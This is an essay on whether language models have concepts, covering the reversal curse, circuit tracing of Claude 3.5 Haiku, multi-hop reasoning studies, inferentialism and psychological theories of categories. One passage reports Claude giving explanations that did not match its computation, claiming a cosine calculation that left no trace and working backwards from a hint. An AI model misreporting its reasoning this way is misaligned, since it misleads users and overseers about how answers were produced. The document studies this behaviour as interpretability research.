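Berglund and colleagues posted a summary of their paper online, where one commenter complained that training on reversed text side-steps the problem. The interesting finding, on this view, was that learning "A is B" doesn't lead to "B is A", and a model that has to see both hasn't inferred one from the other. Another commenter replied that nobody knows how people learn facts, and that for all we know the brain does something equivalent to training in both directions.

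Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, partly avoid the complaint. They added sentences that carry no information about who is married to whom, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". A one-billion-parameter Llama model then answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the added sentences. Its accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token names but only 10% with three-token names. The method also taught the model to answer, wrongly, that the wife of Bob is Bob. The model learned this error faster than it learned the reversals and never fully lost it.

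Even when a remedy works, the model may simply have learned each fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* on models trained to fill in hidden words. On Berglund's invented celebrities, these models correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions with one training method and 45.0% with another. Both scores fell to zero when the training never required the models to predict the name that came first.

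The researchers then compared the models' activations at the point where the answer was due. The activation for a fact was far from the activation for its reverse. They also trained a linear probe on differences between activations, to test whether it could recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. With one training method, the probe couldn't distinguish this step from the step between two unrelated facts. With the other, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same person. They conclude that the models probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, though a nonlinear connection between them remains possible.

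This is probably right, but the activations are not ideal evidence for it. When answering, a model is about to write "Bob" in one case and "Alice" in the other, so its activations would probably differ even if both answers drew on a single stored fact. A better test would be to edit the fact in one direction and see whether the answer in the other direction also changes.

### The effect in current models

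*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) reports the largest recent test on natural facts, which covered 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A direct question gave the part of the fact that the article mentioned first and asked for the second, and a reverse question did the opposite. For instance, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which band played its first gig there. The comparison used only facts that the model could complete when given the original passage.

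Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, though the gap was much smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. When it could reason before answering, the nine-point gap shrank to two points. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning helps even with simple facts like these, partly because it gives the model more computation and partly because writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall.

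The curse could persist despite the small gap, because many facts in Wikipedia presumably appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order, which would hide it. In fine-tuning experiments, where researchers know that the reverse is missing, ordinary training still gave scores near zero in 2026. The models were small, though, with one billion parameters in Ma's experiments and four billion in Coda-Forno's.

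Calderon and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the questions. Reverse questions were then no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier. The researchers take this to show that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a model that stored the association in only one direction could do just as well. If "Oasis" is among the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk club, the direction it learned, and check that the club matches the question. Similarly, someone with a paper phone book can find whose number they have if they are given a list of candidates to look up.

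### Entertaining a thought and retrieving a fact

Someone might argue from the reversal curse that models lack concepts, as follows. Anyone who has the concepts ALICE, BOB and WIFE can think that Bob's wife is Alice. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" can't come up with this, so it lacks at least one of those concepts.

The generality constraint supports the opening premise only if "think" means entertaining a thought, that is, grasping what it would be for the thought to be true. A person can entertain a thought without believing it, remembering it or inferring it. Someone who has never heard of Uriah Hawthorne can entertain the thought that he composed *Abyssal Melodies* as soon as another person mentions it, though they couldn't have produced it a moment earlier. The second premise is about producing the thought unaided, so the two premises use "think" in different senses and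 the conclusion doesn't follow.

The comparison with random names illustrates this. The constraint applies to true and false thoughts alike, so a thinker with the relevant concepts must be able to entertain both the thought that Hawthorne composed the piece and the thought that Daphne Barrington did. A model that gives the two names equal probability has a gap in its knowledge of which thought is true, but it may still have both thoughts available. The equal probabilities don't show that it does, since giving a word some probability isn't the same as entertaining a thought. The experiments with facts in the prompt are better evidence on this point, and they mostly favour the model.

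The reversal curse violates Evans's generality constraint if being able to entertain a thought requires being able to reach it from any of its parts without help. But on that reading, anyone who forgets a name they once knew has lost a concept, which is implausible. Evans wrote of having the *conceptual resources* for a thought, and a person can still have those resources when recall fails.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity doesn't support the argument either. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" express different thoughts, and one can be true without the other. The reversal curse concerns a single state of affairs described from either end, as in "John loves the girl" and "the girl is loved by John."

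Wang and Sun's conjecture raises a more serious problem for concepts. Suppose a model has one representation of Bob for reading about him and a separate, unconnected one for naming him. For Evans, thoughts about Bob share a common element, and here there would be none. Each representation might combine freely with others of its own kind and still not be a concept of Bob. The earlier finding that Claude uses partly different features to recognise a smile and to draw one is at least consistent with such a split.

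Researchers could test the conjecture by copying activations from one prompt into another, as Dumas and colleagues did in their translation experiments. They would take the activation of a model that is about to write "Uriah Hawthorne" and insert it in place of his name in a second prompt. That prompt would ask a question that the model can answer when it reads the name. If the model still answered correctly, it would be using the same representation to write the name and to read it.

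### Identity and inverse relations

Perhaps the curse is instead evidence that models lack particular concepts. If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, and someone who didn't see this would hardly have the concept of identity. Similarly, someone who thinks that Mary is Tom's mother but can't see that Tom is Mary's child has a poor grasp of the concept MOTHER.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" is a misleading shorthand, because the valid reverse of a sentence uses the inverse relation, and merely swapping A and B may not give a true sentence. "Bob is a plumber" doesn't mean that any given plumber is Bob, and a model that reversed every sentence of this form would understand "is" less well than one that reversed none.

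For the valid cases, though, the models seem to grasp the relation but not apply it to the facts they have stored. Gemini reverses identity statements nearly perfectly when they are in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues describe the curse as a failure to learn from a pattern in the training data, where people often state the same fact in both orders. The models did learn the pattern well enough to use it on text in their prompts. But training them on a new fact in one order doesn't also store it in the other, and nothing in next-token training requires that it should.

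The reversal curse has exceptions. Lampinen's team found that models fine-tuned on a large, connected body of invented knowledge got some reversals right, at a rate above chance, without any help. They suggest that a model may draw on other facts it has learned. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, which makes it more likely to associate eagles with birds. They note that this would be reasoning by association and not necessarily by logic.

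What the curse does count against is a certain picture of how a model stores facts. On the view of concepts as mental representations, a belief is a structure built from concepts, and it is available to any piece of reasoning that involves one of them. Facts in a model's weights don't seem to be available in this way. Whether they lack the structure or only an index to it is harder to say, since every entry in the phone book has both parts too. If they lack the structure, then a model could have concepts in the thoughts it forms while processing a prompt, and have very few beliefs, in the philosopher's sense, when it isn't processing anything. (Failures on questions that require chaining two stored facts bear on this as well.)

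### Do people have a reversal curse?

People also find it harder to recall sequences backwards than forwards, as experiments have repeatedly shown. Reciting the alphabet backwards, for example, is slow. Berglund's team cite a claim that the two directions rely on different mechanisms, because changing the look and layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall. They add that primates often fail to carry over what they have learned from one order in time to the other. *The "Reversal Curse"*, an online essay, argues that the curse is simply this asymmetry of recall, which would mean it is not evidence of bad logic.

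Sequences such as the alphabet are a poor match for facts, however, because someone who can't recite a poem backwards hasn't failed to draw a conclusion from it. Learning vocabulary is a closer comparison. An English speaker learning French may understand *petit* immediately when reading but fail to think of it when trying to say "small". This is a one-way association between two items, much like the one between Hawthorne and his composition, but nobody would conclude that the student lacks the concept SMALL.

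The effect is larger in the fine-tuned GPT-3 than in people. The student will produce *petit* some of the time, whereas the model did no better than chance, and Berglund and colleagues know of no effect as stark in people. The nine-point gap for GPT-5 looks more like the human effect, but that may be in large part because facts often appear in both orders on the web.

Another reply is that people can reverse a fact once they attend to it. Someone asked to think about the sentence on Tereshkova can say at once who the first woman in space was. But the fair comparison is with a model that has the sentence in its prompt, and such a model usually succeeds too. Calderon and colleagues compare models' failures to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but find it only after some effort. Reasoning seems to help GPT-5 recall facts in roughly the way that effort helps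 people recall the word.

The more telling difference arises when the fact is first learned. People usually think about a fact as they learn it, which may be why they can later recall it in either direction. One of the commenters on Berglund's summary guessed that the brain expands a fact into logically related statements before memorising it. Ordinary training has no such stage, and Lampinen's method in effect adds one by having a model write out the reversals first. Recalling a fact also doesn't normally change a model's weights. A person who remembers that the band was Oasis will probably find it easier the next time, but a model that reasons its way to the answer will have to do so again.

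## Do features play the inferential role that concepts play?

Someone who saw no connection between being a bachelor and being unmarried would hardly have the concept BACHELOR, however good they were at picking out bachelors. Inferential accounts of concepts generalise from such cases and hold that a concept's role in inference makes it the concept it is. The responses of Brandom's parrot have no such role.

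In most experiments so far, researchers changed a feature and recorded what the model wrote. To look for the feature's inferential role, they also have to find out which features activate it and which ones it activates.

### What three accounts require

Peacocke's standard example is conjunction, the concept that "and" expresses. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), he says that a thinker who possesses it must find certain transitions compelling: from p and q as separate premises to "p and q", and from "p and q" to each of p and q. The thinker must find them *primitively* compelling, meaning compelling without further reasoning, and must do so because they have these forms.

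A small network shows how much this asks of a feature. One unit has the value 1 when the text says that it is cold, another has the value 1 when the text says that it is wet, and a third computes

ReLU(cold + wet − 1)

which is 1 if the text says both and 0 otherwise. This gets one conjunction right, but the network would need another such unit for every other pair of claims, and 1,000 claims make 499,500 pairs. Even with all of them, it would not be making the transitions because of their form. For that, it would need a single mechanism that accepts any two claims, and so some way of binding fillers to roles, like the one McCoy's team found evidence for in GPT-OSS.

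In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who says that the bridge is red is also committed to its being coloured, loses the right to call it green all over, and owes a reason if someone asks for one. Other speakers keep score of these commitments, and to grasp a claim is to know how making it would change the score. Brandom calls this the game of giving and asking for reasons. A feature can't play this game, because nobody can ask a feature for its reasons. At most, a feature could help the model play, for example by leading it to reject "the bridge is green" after it has written that the bridge is red.

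In the conceptual role semantics that the philosopher Ned Block set out in 1986, a representation's conceptual role is its causal role in reasoning and deciding, including its links to perception and action. The theory is about causes inside the head and doesn't mention norms. Conceptual role is one of two components of meaning, and the other concerns what the representation refers to. Block recalled that in his first physics course, nobody defined "momentum", "energy" and "mass" in words he already knew. He learned how the new terms related to one another and to some old ones, and how to use them to get the right answers.

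Block's account is the least demanding of the three. It requires a feature to have regular causes and effects among other features and to combine with them to produce further states. A circuit describes such links, so interpretability research can test this account more directly than the other two.

### How researchers trace a circuit

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) present a method for tracing how a model arrives at its next word on a particular prompt. They first replace the part of each transformer layer that is hardest to interpret, a block of neurons that processes each token's activation separately. To do this, they train a transcoder to predict the output of these blocks using sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the blocks' output at that layer and every later one. They call the model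 with these features in place of its neurons the replacement model.

The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident, so the test was harder than one on ordinary text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the copy deviates from the original model. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, at their original values. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original's output. They then draw an attribution graph of the corrected copy, in which each node is an active feature, an input token, an error term or a possible output. An arrow's strength is the activation of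 the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the strengths of the arrows pointing at a feature add up to its total input.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" is active only if its input exceeds 3. It receives 4 × 0.5 from a feature for Texas, 3 × 0.6 from a feature for saying a capital city, and 2 × 0.2 from a feature for Dallas:

2.0 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 4.2

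The feature is active. Without the input from Texas, its total input would be 2.2, and without the input from the capital, it would be 2.4, so the feature needs both to be active. The direct arrow from Dallas provides about a tenth of the input.

Real graphs can have millions of arrows even for short prompts. An algorithm removes the least important nodes, typically cutting their number by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

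Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. The error terms have no interpretation. The copy may also reach the same output in a different way from the original model, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, so they show what can happen in a model but not what usually happens. According to Anthropic, understanding one graph takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of tens of words.

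### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might instead have memorised a similar sentence or learned that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas".

Lindsey and colleagues found the two steps. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate features for Texas. Meanwhile, features for the idea of a capital, one of which also responds to the word for it in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian, activate features that promote naming a capital city. These and the Texas features together raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote that word. The graph also contains a direct arrow from the Dallas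 features to the features for saying "Austin".

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then replaced the middle step. They took the California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland and activated them in the Dallas prompt, while suppressing the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a 97% probability for that answer. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta" (78%). Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria" (92%), "Beijing" (66%) and "Constantinople" (93%), but only when the researchers multiplied them by eight, compared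 with two for the American states. They suggest that places other than states fit less naturally into this circuit.

If the shortcut had mostly determined the answer, the model should have kept answering "Austin", because "Dallas" was still in the prompt. The swaps also show that the later part of the circuit isn't tied to Texas, since it can take another place and return that place's capital. This comes close to what Block's account requires, because the Texas features have identifiable causes, combine with features for other things, and affect the result predictably.

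However, no single feature plays this role. The researchers found several features for different Texas-related contexts, including one for the state's law and government, and grouped them because they seemed to have the same function on this prompt. They settled the groups before running the interventions, so they didn't choose them to fit the results. But on a question about Texan courts, the law feature would probably need its own group. One feature in the group for saying "Austin" is active on landmarks in central Texas, and is included only because it promotes the word. The inferential role therefore belongs to a group of features, and which features belong together depends on the question.

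### How often do models take both steps?

Several studies have tried to measure how common such chains are. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types. For example, to complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model has to identify Stevie Wonder before it can name his mother.

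To test the first step, they compared this prompt with one about another song, such as "Thriller". They used the logit lens to check whether the model's inner layers gave "Stevie" a higher probability when the song was his. At the best layer, they did so for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance is 50%. To test the second step, they nudged the activation to make "Stevie" more probable and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, so the largest model did better than the smallest only on the first step.

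In the smallest model, both tests succeeded on 46% of prompts, against 25% by chance. But the tests succeeded separately on 71% and 64% of prompts, so both would succeed on about 45% if the results were independent. The average therefore adds little to the evidence for each step alone. Some types of question did much better. In the largest model, both tests succeeded on more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. Yang and colleagues add that they looked for only one route through the model, one layer at a time, so they may have underestimated how often it takes both steps.

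Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined why models fail at two-step inferences. They wrote 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each of six models, they removed any query the model could still answer without the song's title or without the word "performer", since it was probably using a shortcut. They then compared the queries the model got right with those it got wrong even though it could answer each half separately.

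Researchers tested what an activation encoded by inserting it into another prompt that led the model to name and describe something. The activation at the end of a phrase like "the performer of Imagine" made the models name the right person, in this case John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases, and often did so even for queries that the model got wrong. In the 40-layer version of Llama 2, the middle answer, such as John Lennon, first appeared at about layer 8 on average, and the final answer at about layer 17.

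This order may explain the failures. If the early layers store the fact about Lennon's wife, and the model identifies Lennon only after those layers have run, it can no longer use the fact. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying an activation from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through some of the layers a second time. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit because it counts a query as repaired if any of many choices worked, and a few might have worked by luck.

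In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich distinguished beliefs from other states that carry information by how freely they combine. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield a conclusion, whereas the information we use to parse sentences is available only to the system that parses them. A fact that the model can use only if the question reaches it early enough falls in between. The model uses it in some inferences but not in others that need it just as much, for reasons unrelated to its content.

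Later results are mixed. Yang, Kassner and colleagues screened out shortcuts more strictly in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). The best models combined known facts in about 80% of cases when the middle step was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of two-step questions without writing out any steps, compared with about 10% for GPT-4.

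The facts in these questions may have appeared together in training, as Dallas, Texas and Austin surely did. Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled this out in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024) by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. When two facts appeared only in separate documents, the models did no better than chance on questions that combined them, unless they could write out the steps. They also succeeded when the facts had appeared together in training. As with the reversal curse, the models could use what they had learned when it was in their context, but couldn't always draw on it from their weights alone. The Dallas circuit is therefore good evidence that a model can chain two facts internally, but weak evidence that it can do so with any two facts it knows.

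### Is the transition an inference or an association?

Hearing "salt" makes people think of pepper, but they don't infer pepper from salt. An association depends on how often two things have gone together, whereas an inference depends on whether one thing supports the other. A model trained to predict text could easily have learned to go from Dallas to Texas by association.

The second step could also be associative. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" raise the probability of several sports, while features for Jordan raise the probability of basketball and lower that of football. These effects add up to favor "basketball". The Dallas circuit could work similarly. Some features promote capital cities, others promote words related to Texas, and Austin is the only word that both groups strongly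 promote. On this reading, the model finds the overlap between two sets of associations without representing that one place is the capital *of* the other.

The swaps don't rule this out, because "capital" and "California" also overlap at Sacramento. A better test would use questions for which the overlap gives the wrong answer. For example, the capital of the state directly north of the one containing Dallas is Oklahoma City, but "capital" and "Texas" still overlap at Austin. Current models can presumably get this right, at least when they write out their reasoning. Tracing how a model answers without writing out its reasoning could show whether features for Oklahoma take over from those for Texas before the capital features have their effect.

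The distinction between transitions based on form and those based on association may matter less for Block, who requires a causal role in reasoning but says little about what makes a transition reasoning. It matters a great deal for Peacocke, since someone who moved from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold" only because the phrases often occur together would not be making the transition because of its form.

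### Which inferences make a concept?

Even if the model infers Austin from Texas, that inference may have nothing to do with possessing the concept TEXAS. People who think Houston is the capital of Texas have a false belief about Texas, which they couldn't have without the concept. An inferential account therefore has to say which inferences a thinker must make to have the concept, and which merely reflect the thinker's beliefs.

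W. V. Quine's arguments in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) make it hard to identify the essential inferences as those that are true by definition, like the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". He argued that nobody had explained truth by definition without going in a circle, and that we could give up any statement if enough of our other beliefs changed. Hilary Putnam pointed out that even "cats are animals", which looks like a definition, could prove false, because cats might turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. We would then say that we had been wrong about cats, which we could hardly say if being an animal were part of the concept.

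Peacocke's choice of conjunction makes sense, because a short list of essential inferences looks most plausible for logical concepts. But even basic logical inferences have been disputed. Vann McGee argued in 1985 that modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and p to q, fails for some complicated conditionals. Most logicians think he was mistaken, but as Timothy Williamson later stressed, nobody thinks he lacked the concept IF.

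Arithmetic gives the clearest example of this problem inside a model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. The second set includes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that activates features for sums ending in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the addition features are also active in quite different contexts that require adding two numbers. The step from 6 and 9 to a final 5 seems a fair candidate for an inference essential to the concept of addition, if any inference is. But the feature works like an entry in a table, and the model needs others for other pairs of digits, like the network with one unit per conjunction. People also learn sums from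 a table, but most can work out a sum by counting if they forget it.

Someone who accepts Quine's criticism could say that all of a concept's inferences help to fix it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that this view, a form of holism, makes concepts too unstable. Learning who the new governor is would change your concept of Texas. No two people would share the concept, so they couldn't even disagree about Texas. A holist might reply that their concepts only have to be similar. But to say that "Texas" has a similar role in two minds, we must first match up the other items it connects to. "Austin" in one mind has to be the same concept as "Austin" in the other, so we still need to know what makes two people's concepts the same.

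Grindrod, who defends a holism based on which words a model places close together, replies that researchers already compare models' word spaces without matching their dimensions, by checking whether a word has the same nearest neighbours in each. If "bridge" is closest to "viaduct", "tunnel" and "ferry" in two models, the models represent it similarly to that extent, even if one has 300 dimensions and the other 4,000.

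This is a reasonable reply for words, because researchers can match "viaduct" in one model to "viaduct" in another by its spelling. Features have no spelling, so to say that the Texas features of two models have the same neighbours, we would first have to match the neighbouring features some other way, and even dictionaries trained on the same activations with different random seeds may share fewer than half their entries. Fodor and Lepore's objection is therefore harder to answer for features than for words.

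An attribution graph doesn't separate the connections that make up a concept from those that reflect beliefs about its subject. It shows how strong each connection is for only one prompt, and a strong connection may represent a fact that the model could lose without losing the concept. Researchers could get somewhat further by editing a model to treat Houston as the capital of Texas and tracing its answers to other questions about Texas. If the Texas features kept their other connections, the link to Austin would look like a belief about Texas and not part of what the features mean. But repeating this for every connection might show that each one is dispensable on its own, as Quine would expect.

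### Does the model follow a reason?

Paul Boghossian has argued that inferring requires taking one's premises to support one's conclusion and drawing the conclusion because of that. A pocket calculator moves from "36 + 59" to "95" because of how it is built. The premises support the result, but the calculator doesn't give that answer because they support it, as a person adding up a bill does. The Dallas graph doesn't appear to contain the kind of state Boghossian describes either. It has features for Texas and for capitals, but none that represents Texas as a reason for the answer.

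The requirement that a thinker take the premises to support the conclusion may be too strong. If taking them this way is a further belief, the thinker must infer from that belief too, which requires another belief, and so on. Lewis Carroll made a similar point in 1895 with a tortoise who accepts every premise, including the premise that the conclusion follows, and still declines to draw the conclusion. At some point a thinker must move from one thought to another without such a belief. People also make everyday inferences too fast to reflect on them. Someone asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may be aware only of the word "Austin".

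A weaker condition is that the transition should be sensitive to the premise. Someone who answers "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas should answer differently if told to suppose that Dallas is in Ohio. A calculator could satisfy a version of this condition, since its answer changes when the numbers do, so the condition doesn't distinguish a thinker from every machine. But it would distinguish the two-step path from the shortcut, which would keep promoting "Austin" whatever the prompt said about Dallas.

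Brandom cares less about what goes on inside a speaker than about whether the speaker can give reasons and answer for them. Chatbots readily give reasons, but these don't always match what produced the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which the traced circuit doesn't use. On a question that required the square root of 0.64, the features showed the intermediate step that Claude wrote down, the square root of 64. On a question that required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it.

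People also give explanations that don't match what caused their answers. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently explained their choices by factors that had played no part in them. Describing the school method still justifies the answer 95, whatever caused it. The cosine case is worse, because the stated steps neither caused the answer nor support it. A speaker who did this whenever a question got difficult would be bad at giving reasons, but even giving reasons badly requires taking part in Brandom's game.

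### Do language models support inferentialism?

Some philosophers go further and propose that inferentialism is the right theory of meaning for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) defend Brandom's version. They argue that truth-conditional theories of meaning don't suit a system whose standard of truth is its training data, because such theories would make its sentences meaningless, which seems counterintuitive. Brandom explains content by the norms governing language use, not by speakers' mental states, so we can apply his theory to a model without settling whether it has a mind. Arai and Tsugawa locate these norms in training on human preferences and suggest that truth for a model is a kind of consensus.

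The argument from meaninglessness is weak, because critics dispute whether language models' sentences mean anything apart from what readers make of them. The main rival to inferentialism here is the distributional view, developed in Grindrod's holism, that a word's meaning lies in the contexts in which it occurs. Inferentialism has an advantage over this view in explaining opposites. "Hot" and "cold" occur in very similar contexts, so a model will tend to place them close together, but "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". The antonym circuit in Claude shows that models register opposites as opposites, which closeness alone doesn't explain.

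Arai and Tsugawa also claim that models process language without representing the world. This fits poorly with the Dallas experiments, in which replacing the features for one state with those for another changed the model's answer to one that was correct for the second state. It is hard to describe this without saying that the features stand for states. Brandom could accept that description, since he agrees that claims are about things and explains this by their inferential role. An inferentialist can therefore accept that the Texas features are about Texas, provided that their role in the circuit explains why they are, and not the other way round.

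Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge a tension between Brandom's theory, which concerns whole claims and the relations between them, and networks that compute with long lists of numbers. They also say their proposal needs more empirical support. Grindrod distinguishes two views of what such support could show. On the bold view, the success of language models is evidence about how human language gets its meaning. On the modest view, which he adopts, we can ask which picture of meaning a model's design suggests without concluding that it is true of us. Circuits in Claude could support inferentialism about Claude while leaving open whether human concepts work the same way.

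A deeper objection concerns the norms. Arai and Tsugawa cite Murray Shanahan's view that a language model has no notion of truth or falsehood, because it can't exercise these concepts in anything like the way we do. On Brandom's account, exercising them means keeping score, which involves tracking what others are committed to, challenging them, and withdrawing one's own claims when a challenge succeeds. The people who rate a model's answers during training keep score of the model, but it doesn't keep score of them, and the training adjusts its weights without giving it a reason. In conversation, a chatbot can challenge a user, hold them to something they said earlier, and withdraw its own claims. But a minute later it may tell someone else the opposite of what it told this user, and nobody can hold it to either claim. An attribution graph couldn't settle whether the chatbot undertakes commitments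 in these conversations.

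## Do graded activations fit psychological theories of concepts?

A feature can be weakly active, strongly active or anything in between. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people's categories also come in degrees. For example, most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Graded activation could therefore count in favour of treating features as concepts, if its strength varies in the way that people's judgements do. This is so even though some relations between concepts are all-or-nothing, such as "bachelor" implying "unmarried".

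### Why psychologists gave up definitions

According to the classical theory, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions met by everything that falls under the concept and by nothing else. BACHELOR would consist of UNMARRIED and MAN. The theory explains how people learn a concept (they put the parts together) and how they apply it (they check each condition). But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there are hardly any definitions that everyone accepts. Philosophers have been trying to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief since Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to it in 1963.

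Psychologists' doubts came from experiments. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) asked 400 students to list the attributes of 120 things from six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. Four categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and the other two had none. Most of the shared attributes also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" does for fruit. Instead, the members had what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, in which each shares some attributes with some of the others.

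Rosch already had other people's ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of its category. To compare the ratings with the lists, Rosch and Mervis gave each item a family resemblance score. They counted how many of the category's 20 members had each attribute, then added up the counts for the item's attributes. The scores ranked the members much as the typicality ratings did, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94 across the six categories. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a category has a definition because they think of its best examples.

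Typicality also affects how people sort things. They are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. This is compatible with concepts being definitions, but definitions don't explain it. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, found that people agreed about clear cases, such as that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. People disagreed about bookends, and often contradicted their own answers from an earlier session.

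Still, an atypical member of a category can fully belong to it, as a penguin is fully a bird. In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know that both are odd. We therefore can't infer from graded ratings, or from a graded feature, that the underlying concept is graded.

### Prototypes, exemplars and theories

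Three accounts replaced the theory that concepts are definitions. In prototype theory, which grew out of Rosch's work, a concept is a summary of the properties that members typically have, and something belongs to the category if it is similar enough to the summary. Penguins don't fly, but they count as birds because they have enough of the other typical properties.

In exemplar theory, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978, there is no summary. People remember particular cases, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and compare a new thing with all of them. In Robert Nosofsky's version from the 1980s, the similarity between two things is

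similarity(x, y) = exp(−c × d(x, y))

where d is the distance between them, with more weight on the properties a person attends to, and c sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The probability that someone calls x a bird is then

(total similarity of x to stored birds) ÷ (total similarity of x to all stored cases)

For prototype theory, we can use the same formula but replace the stored cases with the average of each category.

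The two can disagree. Suppose someone has to classify animals by size alone, on an invented scale from 0 to 10. They remember three birds, a robin (1), a sparrow (1) and an ostrich (7), and three mammals, a cat (2), a dog (4) and a horse (9). They now come across an emu, with size 6. The average is 3 for birds and 5 for mammals, so with c = 1 prototype theory gives

birds: exp(−3) ≈ 0.05

mammals: exp(−1) ≈ 0.37

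and a probability of about 0.12 that the emu is a bird. Exemplar theory gives

birds: exp(−5) + exp(−5) + exp(−1) ≈ 0.38

mammals: exp(−4) + exp(−2) + exp(−3) ≈ 0.20

and a probability of about 0.65. The emu is unlike the average bird but very like the ostrich.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, exemplar effects are most prominent when people learn artificial categories, and psychologists may well need both accounts to explain all the data.

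Gregory Murphy and Medin objected in 1985 that similarity explains too little, because any two things are alike in countless ways and something has to determine which similarities matter. When a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, we may conclude that he is drunk. Few people would mention pools when describing drunkenness, but being drunk would explain what he did. On their view, now known as the theory-theory, a concept is a node in a body of explanatory beliefs. Susan Carey has used the idea to describe how children come to distinguish weight from density as they acquire a new theory of matter. This view also explains why most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, a case that similarity gets wrong.

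### Why a direction looks like a prototype

Suppose a network records whether an animal flies, sings and has feathers. A robin is (1, 1, 1), a gull is (1, 0, 1) and a penguin is (0, 0, 1). The average of the three is (0.67, 0.33, 1). If the network's bird direction points the same way as this average, each bird's projection on it is proportional to:

robin: 0.67 + 0.33 + 1 = 2.00

gull: 0.67 + 0 + 1 = 1.67

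penguin: 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.00

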